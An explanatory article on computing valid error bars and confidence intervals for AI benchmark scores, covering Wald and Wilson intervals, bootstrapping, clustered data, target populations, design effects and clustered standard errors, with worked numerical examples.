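# Valid uncertainty intervals for AI evaluations with correlated, clustered or uneven data

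## Scores, error bars and what 95% coverage means

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of questions or tasks and receives a score, usually the percentage it gets right. Developers use evaluations to compare models, and safety researchers use them to estimate how often a model does something dangerous. The set of questions is always limited, and other questions of the same kind, or another attempt at the same ones, would have given a somewhat different score. An error bar, or interval, shows how much the score might vary by chance in this way. Most error bars come from a formula that treats the results as independent, but in AI evaluations they often aren't. Questions may share a reading passage, coding tasks may share a repository, and several results may come from one run of an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps). The usual error bar is then often too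 narrow, sometimes several times narrower than it should be.

Suppose a small evaluation has 100 items, each a single question or task, and a system gets 80 of them right. Its score is 80%, and the textbook formula gives a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 72.2% to 87.8%.

### The standard error

The standard error is an estimate of how much the score would vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation. Imagine drawing another 100 items from the same source and testing the same system again, then again. The scores might come out at 77%, 83%, 79% and so on, and the standard deviation of that long list is the quantity that the standard error estimates. Nobody draws up the list. With independent items, the spread among the results of a single evaluation is enough. For item scores s₁ to sₙ with mean s̄, the formula is

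SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

When every item is simply right (1) or wrong (0), this reduces to

SE = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ]

apart from a change of n − 1 to n, which at 100 items alters the answer by half a percent. With s̄ = 0.8 and n = 100 the result is √(0.16/100) = 0.04. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The independence assumption enters at one exact point. The true variance of a mean is

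Var(s̄) = (1/n²) · [ Σ Var(sᵢ) + Σ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items, each pair counted in both orders. If the items are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum vanishes. If results on related items tend to rise and fall together, the covariances are positive, and the formula leaves out a real part of the variance. There are also a great many of them: 100 items make 100 variances but 9,900 covariances, so even weak correlation can add up to more than the part the formula keeps. (Clustered standard errors put the missing terms back.)

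Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, called the Wald interval. The multiplier is 1.96 because a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and by the central limit theorem the mean of many independent results is approximately normal.

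Readers of AI charts should check whether an error bar shows a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Arawjo (2026) found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI laboratories draw error bars at all, they nearly always plot one standard error on either side, often without a label. For the evaluation above, that bar would run from 76% to 84%. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even when everything else about it is right.

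### Coverage

Suppose a thousand laboratories each drew their own 100 items from the same source, tested the same system and computed a 95% interval. The system has one true pass rate over that source. Coverage is the long-run share of such intervals that contain this true rate. The stated 95% is the nominal coverage, and the actual coverage can be much lower.

Coverage is therefore a property of the method that produces the intervals. The single interval from 72.2% to 87.8% either contains the true rate or doesn't, and we can't check which because the true rate is unknown. Researchers usually test claims about coverage in simulations, where they set the true rate themselves. They pick a pass rate, generate thousands of artificial evaluations from it, build an interval for each and count how many intervals contain the chosen rate. The resulting estimate of coverage also has sampling error.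 With 1,000 artificial evaluations, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a reported 94% is consistent with true coverage of 95%.

A second way to check coverage is to use held-out data. Someone with a benchmark of 5,000 items can treat the score on all of them as the truth, draw many subsets of 100, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the full score.

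Both checks can mislead when they ignore clustering. A simulation that generates independent items can show that a method works for independent items, but not that it works for items that share a passage. Drawing a subset item by item at random breaks up the passages, so the naive interval (the one computed as if all results were independent) will pass that test and may still fail in use. To test a method for clustered data, the researcher has to build the clusters into the simulation or draw the subsets passage by passage.

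An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value, so high coverage alone doesn't make a method good. Among methods that reach 95% coverage, the better one gives narrower intervals.

### Where the Wald interval fails, and Wilson's repair

For independent right-or-wrong items, one can compute coverage exactly, without simulation, because the number of right answers among n items has only n + 1 possible values. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, did this for the Wald interval and found that its coverage changes erratically. With 100 items, a nominal 95% interval covers 95.2% of the time when the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% when it is 10.7%. Adding items doesn't reliably improve coverage: at a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 items and 91.9% with 40.

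Their most extreme example resembles a common kind of safety evaluation, in which failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the Wald interval covers it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. When an evaluation records exactly one failure, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592. About 15% of evaluations record exactly one failure, and with the extra item none of their intervals contain the true rate.

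Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but the interval's coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues conclude that such rules can't be trusted.

The interval stops making sense when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. If a system passes all 20 items, then s̄ = 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19 of 20, the upper limit is 104.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. They matter most when an evaluator computes an interval from a few runs. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate software, the usual budget is three runs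 per task configuration. Many configurations end at 0 out of 3 or 3 out of 3, and the Wald interval for a configuration covers the true rate only 25% of the time.

The repair dates from 1927 and bears the name of Edwin Wilson. The Wald interval takes its noise level from the observed score, which is a bad guide when the observed score is 0% or 100%. Wilson's interval uses the noise level that each candidate true rate would imply. It collects every rate p for which

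|s̄ − p| ≤ z √[ p(1 − p) / n ], with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the limits of the interval:

[ s̄ + z²/(2n) ± z √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval replaces the midpoint s̄ with the score one would get after adding z² extra items (about four), half of them right and half wrong. For 80 right out of 100, it runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, close to the Wald interval. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 100%, and for 3 out of 3 from 43.9% to 100%, which is suitably wide because three runs establish little. In the study of software agents, the Wilson interval covers the true score about 95% of the time at every number of runs, including one.

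*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that Wald and Wilson intervals become more similar as the number of cases grows. For an observed rate of 0.88 with 30 cases, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955. With 300 cases, they are 0.843 to 0.917 and 0.838 to 0.912. In Anglin's simulations with high true rates and fewer than 50 cases, Wald coverage is often below 90% and falls to 60% or less at some sample sizes.

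Wilson's interval can also cover too rarely when the true rate is very near 0 or 1. When the true rate is about 0.18/n (0.18% for 100 items), a single success puts the lower limit above the true rate, and Brown and colleagues calculate a coverage of 83.8%. They still recommend the interval for 40 items or fewer. For larger n they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the Wald formula. None of these intervals accounts for dependence between results, so the n in Wilson's formula still has to be a number of independent results.

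### The ordinary bootstrap

Wilson's formula works for proportions only. An evaluator may want an interval for a median completion time, or for a ratio of costs, where no simple formula exists. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced a general procedure. Since nobody can draw fresh samples from the real source of items, one draws them from the best available estimate of it, which is the observed data. For an evaluation of n items the steps are:

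1. Draw n items at random from the n observed items, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the score of this artificial dataset in exactly the same way as the original score.
3. Repeat the two steps many times and keep all the scores.
4. Take the standard deviation of these scores as the standard error.

Hesterberg (2014) considers 1,000 repetitions adequate for rough work and advises 10,000 where accuracy matters (*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). The artificial scores indicate how far the observed score might be from the true score, but they can't give a better estimate because they centre on the observed score.

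The simplest interval to build from the artificial scores is the percentile interval, which is the range left after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. For 80 right out of 100, this gives about 72% to 88%, practically the same as the Wald interval. It also shares the Wald interval's faults. When a system passes everything, every artificial dataset contains only passes, so the interval again has zero width. Anglin finds that at a true rate of 95% the percentile interval rarely reaches its nominal coverage, and proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling, much as Agresti and Coull did for the Wald formula. In the simulations with independent data, this brings coverage to 95% or above.

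Hesterberg argues that the bootstrap is less suited to small samples than to large ones, contrary to common belief. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the percentile interval doesn't account for the noise level itself being an estimate. The ordinary small-sample formula does account for this, by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. For normally distributed data, Hesterberg's figures for the two effects together imply the following coverage.

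| Independent units | Misses on each side | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 94.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 94.4% |

The row for 10 applies to an evaluation with a thousand items from ten repositories if the repositories are the independent units. Such evaluations are more common than ones with only ten items.

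The studentised interval, which Hesterberg calls the bootstrap t, deals with much of this. For each artificial dataset one computes its score s̄′ and also its own standard error SE′, and from them

t′ = (s̄′ − s̄) / SE′

The statistic t′ measures how many standard errors an artificial score lies from the value it is meant to estimate. Its quantiles replace ±1.96. If q₁ is the 2.5% quantile and q₂ the 97.5% quantile, the interval runs from s̄ − q₂·SE to s̄ − q₁·SE, so the upper quantile sets the lower limit. This makes the interval much more accurate when the data have a long tail, as costs and completion times usually do. Hesterberg estimates that for the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the studentised interval needs about 100 observations before its miss rate on each side comes within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needs about 2,400, and the ordinary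 t interval nearly 5,000.

This method requires a standard error for every artificial dataset. The formula gives the standard error of a mean. For other statistics, you can run a second bootstrap inside the first, but this takes much more computation. The method also works poorly for right-or-wrong scores near 100%. If a system passes 19 of 20 items, about 36% of the artificial datasets leave out the one failure, and for those SE′ is zero and t′ has no finite value.

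Miller rightly regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a plain average over many independent items, since the formula gives the same answer. But the two methods can also agree on a wrong answer, because both require independent units (the terms in the formula's sum, or the rows that the bootstrap draws). Suppose an analyst mistakenly enters every result twice, so that 80 out of 100 becomes 160 out of 200. The formula now gives a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4, and so does the ordinary bootstrap, because it draws the 200 rows separately rather than in their identical pairs. Hesterberg's general rule for the bootstrap is to resample in the way the data were drawn, and most methods for dependent data apply this rule.

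### Four departures from independent, equally noisy results

Clustering is the most common form of dependence between results. Results in a cluster share a source and resemble one another. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, repeated trials within one condition share a prompt, a sampled history and a game. The study computed Wilson intervals as if the trials were independent, then computed a second set by resampling whole groups of trials. The second set was wider by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models and by a factor of 7.6 for the pooled estimate. An interval 4.1 times as wide implies about 17 times the variance, so 17 trials carried roughly as much information as one independent result. Some of that difference may depend on what counts as random, since the experimenters presumably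 chose the games and conditions themselves. Even so, the intervals that assumed independence were far too narrow for any claim about games in general.

Data are nested when there are groups inside groups and chance affects the results at each level. In evaluations of software agents, an app contains several scenarios, a scenario has several configurations, and the agent makes several runs at each configuration. If an agent makes ten runs at each of 20 tasks, an analyst who pools everything may report 200 results. But if the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, those 200 results give about as much information as 20 independent results about how it does on tasks of that kind. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to one question in this way.

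Results that are correlated over time often have no natural groups. If an evaluation sends items to a model one after another, a server overload can spoil thirty consecutive answers. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, an early misunderstanding can harm the next few tasks and then fade. In both cases, neighbouring results are alike and distant ones are nearly independent. The remedy is to resample stretches of consecutive results. *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays* establishes conditions under which this gives a valid standard error for a mean, even if the noise level changes along the way.

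The remaining departure is heteroscedasticity, where the noise differs in size from one observation or cluster to another. A system that passes one item half the time and another 99% of the time has a variance of 0.25 on the first and about 0.01 on the second. The standard error formula still works for a simple mean of independent results. Suppose the results have a common mean and variances σ₁² to σₙ². The true variance of their average is Σσᵢ²/n². The formula divides the sample variance by n, and the sample variance has expected value Σσᵢ²/n, so the estimated variance is also Σσᵢ²/n² on average. If the items also differ in their average scores, as right-or-wrong items with unequal noise must, the formula tends to overestimate the error for that fixed list of items, but it is correct for items drawn at random from a larger source. Similarly, Liu (1988), in *Bootstrap Procedures under some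 Non-I.I.D. Models*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap remains valid for certain estimates of a common centre when the observations are independent but come from different distributions.

In a regression, however, uneven noise can make the usual standard error wrong. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to scores against task length, with a third of the tasks short, a third medium and a third long, evenly spaced. The short and long tasks largely determine the slope. If the variance of scores is four times as large at both ends as in the middle, the usual formula makes the standard error of the slope about 13% too small, because it averages the noise over all tasks. One form of the bootstrap keeps the fitted line and resamples the residuals, the gaps between the line and the observed scores. It also understates the standard error, because it moves the noise of long tasks onto medium ones.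 Hesterberg suggests drawing each residual from observations with similar predicted values.

Clusters of different sizes reintroduce the problem even for a simple mean. For example, 100 coding tasks might come from ten repositories, with 55 tasks from one repository and five from each of the other nine. In the extreme case where all the tasks in a repository succeed or fail together, the score is an average of ten independent results with very unequal weights. Its variance is the same as that of an equally weighted average of about three results, and the largest repository accounts for 93% of that variance.

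## Which population the interval describes

The variance calculation for ten uneven repositories treated them as a random sample. If the evaluator only wants to know how a system does on those ten, the differences between them don't add sampling error, and the calculation changes. Whether an interval has 95% coverage depends on which true value it should contain, so the evaluator has to choose a target population, which is the set of items, clusters or conditions that the score should describe.

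### Three targets for one benchmark

Suppose a system attempts 100 coding tasks once each, ten from each of ten repositories, and passes 60. The evaluator might want to estimate its pass rate on these 100 tasks (the fixed-benchmark target), on new tasks from the same ten repositories (the same-sources target), or on tasks from repositories outside the benchmark (the new-sources target). The best estimate is 60% in each case, but the standard errors differ.

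A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose 0.08 of this is run noise, meaning that the system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Another 0.13 comes from differences between tasks in the same repository, and 0.03 from differences between repositories.

For the fixed-benchmark target, repeating the evaluation means running the system again on the same tasks. Only the run noise varies, so the standard error is √(0.08/100), or 2.8 points. For the same-sources target, the tasks also vary, and the standard error is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. For the new-sources target, the repositories vary too, and their differences average out over ten repositories, not 100 tasks, so the standard error is √(0.21/100 + 0.03/10), or 7.1 points. The naive formula gives 4.9 points for all three targets.

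| Target | What is random | What to resample | Standard error | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Runs | Runs within each item | 2.8 points | 99.9% |
| Same sources | Items and runs | Items within each source | 4.6 points | 96.4% |
| New sources | Sources, items and runs | Whole sources | 7.1 points | 82% |

The same interval can be much too wide for one purpose and too narrow for another. Resampling should draw the largest unit that is random. For example, resampling a repository includes its tasks and the random variation in each task's run. An interval for the fixed benchmark requires at least two runs on each item, because a single result can't show how much of the variance is run noise.

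NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency's announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the usual formula gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

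*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) is a set of maths problems in several languages, built from 100 templates with 20 variants each. Its intervals are meant to describe performance on new templates, so it uses the template as its unit. The score of one model in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that error would take about 400 templates.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) compares resampling schemes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from 12 repositories, to find which of 173 systems might trail the leader only by chance. The leading group had 13 systems when tasks were resampled from the whole pool, 12 when they were resampled within repositories, and only 4 when all the tasks of a repository were resampled together. Resampling whole repositories need not enlarge the group, because an easy repository raises every system's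 score, and a shift common to all systems doesn't change their ranking. However, the fall to 4 can't be attributed to clustering alone, because the first two schemes drew 268 tasks at a time, which adds noise, while the clustered scheme kept the noise level of all 500.

### Are benchmark items a sample of anything?

The same-sources and new-sources targets both need a population beyond the benchmark. Miller argues for one roughly as follows:

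1. A score is of interest as evidence of an underlying skill, which the system would also use on questions outside the evaluation.
2. The questions in the evaluation are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions.
3. The draws are independent. Where questions come in groups, the draws of whole groups are independent.
4. There are enough draws for the central limit theorem to apply.

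It follows that the observed mean estimates the super-population mean, and that the usual interval contains that mean about 95% of the time.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since people buy a coding agent to fix new issues rather than 500 issues that programmers have already fixed. Premise 2 is weak because people who build benchmarks usually pick the sources by hand and discard items that fail their checks. They have no list of all possible questions to draw from. If no random draw took place, it isn't clear what "95% of repeated evaluations" refers to. Xu and colleagues concede that the populations in their analysis are modelling targets, and that the released tasks need not be random samples from them.

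*BulkPR-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage queues of proposed code changes, accepts the objection for its own 18 repositories. The suite "is not a probability sample", so its intervals describe only the pools in it. But the intervals come from resampling the 18 repository averages, which measures how much the score depends on the choice of repositories. If only these 18 matter, that choice is fixed, and the interval should come from variation among the three runs on each repository. *SILICA* (2026), a benchmark on inferring the rules of unfamiliar languages, resamples its 192 templates in a similar way but more accurately calls the results "cluster-sensitivity intervals" and says they are not population confidence intervals.

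Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, reply to the objection that the curator's choices implicitly define a population. For example, given a certain mix of mathematics and reading questions, one can construct a distribution from which those questions would be independent draws. This preserves premise 2, but the population is now whatever questions this curator might have written, which may not resemble what users ask.

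Jo and Wilson themselves doubt that the reply extends to wording. One curator's phrasings tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent draws from all the ways of asking a question. To test this, they ran seven open models on eight tasks, using the original wording and many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by about 15 points in the worst cases. A shared style of wording in effect makes the whole benchmark one cluster, so resampling its items can't reveal the error they all share.

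A more modest reply treats the interval as conditional. It shows how uncertain the score would be if new sources differed from the old ones only as random draws do. This seems the most that a hand-built benchmark can support. It isn't quite a lower limit on the real uncertainty, because a curator who deliberately balances topics may get a steadier score than random drawing would. But even rejecting premise 2 altogether doesn't justify making the larger claim without the larger error bar. Someone who reports only run noise can draw conclusions only about these items.

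### Cluster by how the data arose

Even once the population is settled, correlation within clusters doesn't by itself call for clustered standard errors. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice depends on how the data were sampled and how treatments were assigned. Clustering is needed if whole clusters entered the sample together or received a treatment together. They use this to explain why researchers cluster by state, for example, but not by gender.

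Suppose a pool contains 5,000 tasks, 500 from each of ten repositories, with the same variances as before. An evaluator draws 100 tasks at random to estimate the score on all 5,000. Tasks in the same repository are similar, but they are drawn without regard to repository, so drawing an easy task doesn't make the next one more likely to be easy. The naive standard error of 4.9 points is therefore correct. Clustering by repository would raise it to about 7 points and make the interval nearly one and a half times as wide as it should be. Abadie and colleagues use a similar case to argue against the common belief that unnecessary clustering does no harm.

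Assignment matters when an experiment compares two conditions and each task gets only one of them. Suppose half the repositories get a new debugging tool and the rest don't. The evaluator sees results with the tool only for whole repositories at a time, and results without it likewise, so the comparison needs clustering even if the tasks were a random sample. If a coin flip decides for each task separately, and the tasks are a random sample, it doesn't. (When both versions attempt every task, there is no assignment to account for.)

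Some benchmarks contain every source of interest. A company might test an agent on all ten of its own repositories, because those are where the agent will work. The differences between repositories are then part of the quantity it wants to know. No other repository could have appeared in their place, so the right standard error in the earlier example is 4.6 points. If the company instead wants to predict results on repositories it hasn't yet created, the right standard error from the same data is 7.1 points. Abadie and colleagues stress that an evaluator can't tell from the sample which case applies, because that depends on the share of all clusters it contains, which can't be worked out from the sample alone.

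MGSM, a benchmark that translates 250 maths questions into ten languages, has results that can be grouped by question or by language. Miller clusters the translations of each question together because the questions represent a larger set of similar questions. Results within a language may also be correlated, but there is no reason to cluster by language if the claim is only about these ten languages.

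Between the extremes, the choice isn't all or nothing. For the average effect of a treatment, Abadie and colleagues derive

V = q · V₁ + (1 − q) · V_cluster

where q is the share of the population's clusters that are in the sample, V₁ is the variance when all of them are, and V_cluster is the conventional clustered variance. Their example uses 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, covering every state, to estimate how earnings differ with college attendance. The standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own method gives 0.0035, about three times the smaller figure and an eighth of the larger. Their proofs assume many clusters, so a benchmark with ten repositories can borrow the reasoning more safely than the exact formula.

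### Averaging over items or over clusters

The target also determines how to average. Suppose a system passes 72 of a benchmark's 80 tasks from repository A (90%) and 8 of its 20 tasks from repository B (40%).

- Averaging over items gives (72 + 8)/100 = 80%.
- Averaging over repositories gives (90% + 40%)/2 = 65%.

Both calculations are correct. The figure of 80% estimates success on a task drawn from a pool in which A supplies four-fifths of the work, and 65% estimates the average pass rate of a repository. More tasks in the same proportions wouldn't close the gap, which for any number of clusters equals

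item average − cluster average = Cov(cluster size, cluster score) / mean cluster size

Here the covariance is 7.5 and the mean size is 50, so the gap is 0.15. The gap is zero if all clusters have the same size, or if size is uncorrelated with score.

For new tasks from the same two repositories, the repository average also has a larger standard error (5.7 points, versus 3.5 for the item average) because it puts half its weight on B's 20 tasks. An evaluator who knows the intended use can choose weights to match it. If 30% of a customer's work resembles repository B, the relevant estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

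When Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew SWE-bench Verified repositories with equal probability and took equal numbers of tasks from each, the resulting scores averaged 3 to 4 points below the score over all 500 tasks. *BulkPR-Bench* weights its repositories equally, whereas Xu and colleagues pooled 128 coding, 140 language and 50 instruction-following tasks from LiveBench with equal weight per task, and warn that the result isn't the leaderboard's measure. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark on gaps in descriptions of research ideas, reports a source-balanced score beside the ordinary one, so readers can see whether the weighting matters.

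### The finite-population correction

When a sample takes a large share of a limited population, the ordinary standard error is too large. Suppose an evaluator saves money by running n items from a benchmark of N, and wants the score on all N. The n items are already known, so error can come only from the rest. The corrected standard error is

SE = √(1 − n/N) · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the item scores. For 100 items with a score of 80%, the uncorrected figure is 4 points. If the benchmark has 5,000 items, the correction changes this to 3.96. If it has 200 items, the standard error is 2.8 points, and if it has only these 100, it is zero. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use nearly the same factor to calculate how well a small subset reproduces a full benchmark score.

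With clusters, the correction applies separately at each level. Suppose the evaluator draws t of T sources, then k of the N items in each, and runs each item once. For sources of equal size, Qiu's variance formula reduces to

Var = (1 − t/T) · B/t + (1 − k/N) · W/(tk) + R/(tk)

where B is the variance between sources, W the variance between items within a source, and R the run noise. Drawing 8 of 10 repositories multiplies the between-source term by 1 − 8/10, so four-fifths of it disappears. The run noise has no correction, since a system can always run again. Leaving the corrections out made Qiu's predictions of the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench noticeably worse.

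The three targets are special cases of this formula. If T and N are both very large, no term shrinks, and the formula gives the variance for new sources. If t = T, the first term is zero, which leaves the same-sources variance. If k = N as well, only run noise remains. The value of T depends on the claim. An evaluator who runs all 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified can set T = 12 for a claim about those 12, but not for a claim about Python software in general.

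Researchers who test methods on subsets of a benchmark sometimes have to undo the finite-population correction, because otherwise the test can make a poor method look good. If each subset contains 250 of a benchmark's 500 items, the subset supplies half the data behind the full score. An interval with only 71% of the width it needs for new items will then still contain the full score 95% of the time. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how AI search engines' answers vary when someone repeats a question, divided its measured errors by √(1 − n/N) to undo the correction.

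## Correlation within clusters and the clustered standard error

When the clusters in an evaluation are a sample from a larger population, results from the same cluster have covariances that the naive formula leaves out. If all clusters have the same size and the same internal correlation, multiplying the naive formula by a single factor corrects it. The clustered standard error needs neither condition, because it estimates the covariances from the results.

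### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has G clusters of m items each, so n = Gm items in all. Each score is the sum of the overall mean, an effect that every item in the cluster shares (an easy passage helps with all its questions), and a remainder specific to the item and the run. Call the variance of the shared effect B and the total variance of a single score σ². Two items from one cluster have only the shared effect in common, so their covariance is B and their correlation is

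ρ = B / σ²

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. At ρ = 0, two items from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and at ρ = 1, all items in a cluster succeed or fail together.

The variance of the mean contains n variances of size σ². Each item also has m − 1 companions in its cluster, which makes n(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Covariances between clusters are zero. Therefore

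Var(s̄) = (1/n²) · [ nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ² ] = (σ²/n) · [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The first factor is the naive variance, and the second is the design effect, a term from survey research. In the earlier example of ten repositories with ten tasks each, the variance between repositories was 0.03 out of a total of 0.24, so ρ is 0.125 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.125 = 2.125. Multiplying the naive standard error of 4.9 points by √2.125 gives 7.1 points, the figure for new repositories.

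An interval that ignores the design effect is too narrow by a factor of the design effect's square root. If there are enough clusters for the normal approximation to hold, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls as follows.

| Design effect | Width of the naive interval, as a share of the correct width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 89% |
| 2 | 71% | 83% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 32% | 46% |

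Even a small ρ can make the naive interval much too narrow when clusters are large, because the design effect formula multiplies ρ by the cluster size. With ρ = 0.01 and 500 items per cluster, the design effect is 6 and the naive interval covers the true value only 58% of the time.

When cluster sizes differ, Anglin considers the average size a reasonable substitute for m. This works if the sizes are similar. If ρ is the same in every cluster, the exact replacement is Σm_c²/n, where m_c is the size of cluster c, because a cluster of m_c items contains m_c(m_c − 1) covariances. For example, if 100 tasks include 55 from one repository and five from each of nine others, the average size is 10 but Σm_c²/n is 32.5. At ρ = 0.125, the design effect is then 4.9, more than double the 2.1 calculated from the average size.

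The correlation can also be negative. Suppose a benchmark asks every question in two forms, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and a system always says "yes". It gets exactly one question in each pair right, so ρ = −1 and, with m = 2, the design effect is zero. The score is 50% for any sample of pairs, so the naive interval is much too wide.

### Effective sample size

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would give the same precision. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The ρ for answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers gave the same precision as 407 independent ones.

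More answers to the same prompts would hardly have helped. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches G/ρ, which here is 120/0.258 = 465. That limit is fewer than 60 above the current effective sample size, while doubling the number of prompts would have added 407.

The effective sample size depends on both the statistic and the data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for one about the 95th percentile. Two results from the same cluster may usually fall on the same side of the median without both being extreme. An effective sample size computed for a benchmark's average score therefore doesn't apply to, say, the rate of its worst failures.

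An evaluator can put the effective sample size into Wilson's formula, which requires a number of independent results. For 80 right out of 100 with a design effect of 2, n becomes 50 and the interval widens from 71.1%–86.7% to 67.0%–88.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a model of the correlated counts themselves. Still, the heuristic is far better than ignoring the clusters. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, often generate their prompts from a modest number of templates. Suppose 300 prompts from 30 templates produce no failures. Wilson's upper limit for the failure rate is 1.3% if the prompts are independent, but 6.6% if ρ is 0.5. The evaluator can't estimate ρ from these results, because they are all the same, and has to take it from a similar evaluation or try several values.

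### The clustered standard error

In real benchmarks, clusters differ in size and in how strongly their items are correlated. The clustered standard error allows for both:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every score to get the residuals.
2. Add up the residuals within each cluster, and call the sum r_c.
3. Square each r_c and add the squares.
4. Divide by n² and take the square root.

SE_clustered = √( Σ r_c² ) / n

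Suppose a system correctly answers 16 of 20 questions spread over five passages. At the overall rate of 80%, it should get 4.8 questions right on a passage with six, so if it gets all six right, that passage has a residual sum of 1.2.

| Passage | Questions | Right | Right at 80% | Residual sum | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
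| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 4.8, and √4.8/20 is 11.0 points. The naive formula gives 8.9.

Multiplying out r_c² shows why this works, because it gives the square of every residual in the cluster and the product of every pair. The squares add up to the naive variance, and the products estimate the missing covariances. Miller writes the formula as the naive variance plus these products. If residuals in a cluster tend to have the same sign, the products are positive and the standard error is larger than the naive one. If the residuals are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the two standard errors are close. The method never multiplies residuals from different clusters, so it assumes that the clusters are independent.

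The clustered standard error assumes almost nothing about correlation within clusters. The true variance of s̄ is the sum of the variances of the cluster totals, divided by n², and each r_c² estimates the variance of its own cluster's total. The formula therefore allows ρ to be 0.6 in one passage and zero in the next, or the system to pass every task in one repository with certainty and each task in another with probability one half. The same method works in a regression if each residual is multiplied by the item's predictor values before summing. This also corrects the standard error of a slope when scores are noisier for some task lengths than for others.

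The method needs many clusters because each r_c² is a single squared observation, which is a very poor estimate of a variance. Only the average over many clusters is reliable. For equal clusters with normally distributed totals, the typical error in the estimated standard error is about 24% with 10 clusters, 10% with 50 and 4% with 250, regardless of the number of items per cluster.

With few clusters, the clustered standard error is also too small on average, because the residuals are measured from the observed mean, which each cluster has pulled towards its own results. With only one cluster, the residuals add up to zero, so the standard error is zero however uncertain the score is. The usual remedy is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) do in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. In the example with five passages, this raises the standard error from 11.0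 to 12.2 points. Stronger corrections are available in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026). *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) proves that having many clusters isn't enough to make the standard error reliable if one of them dominates.

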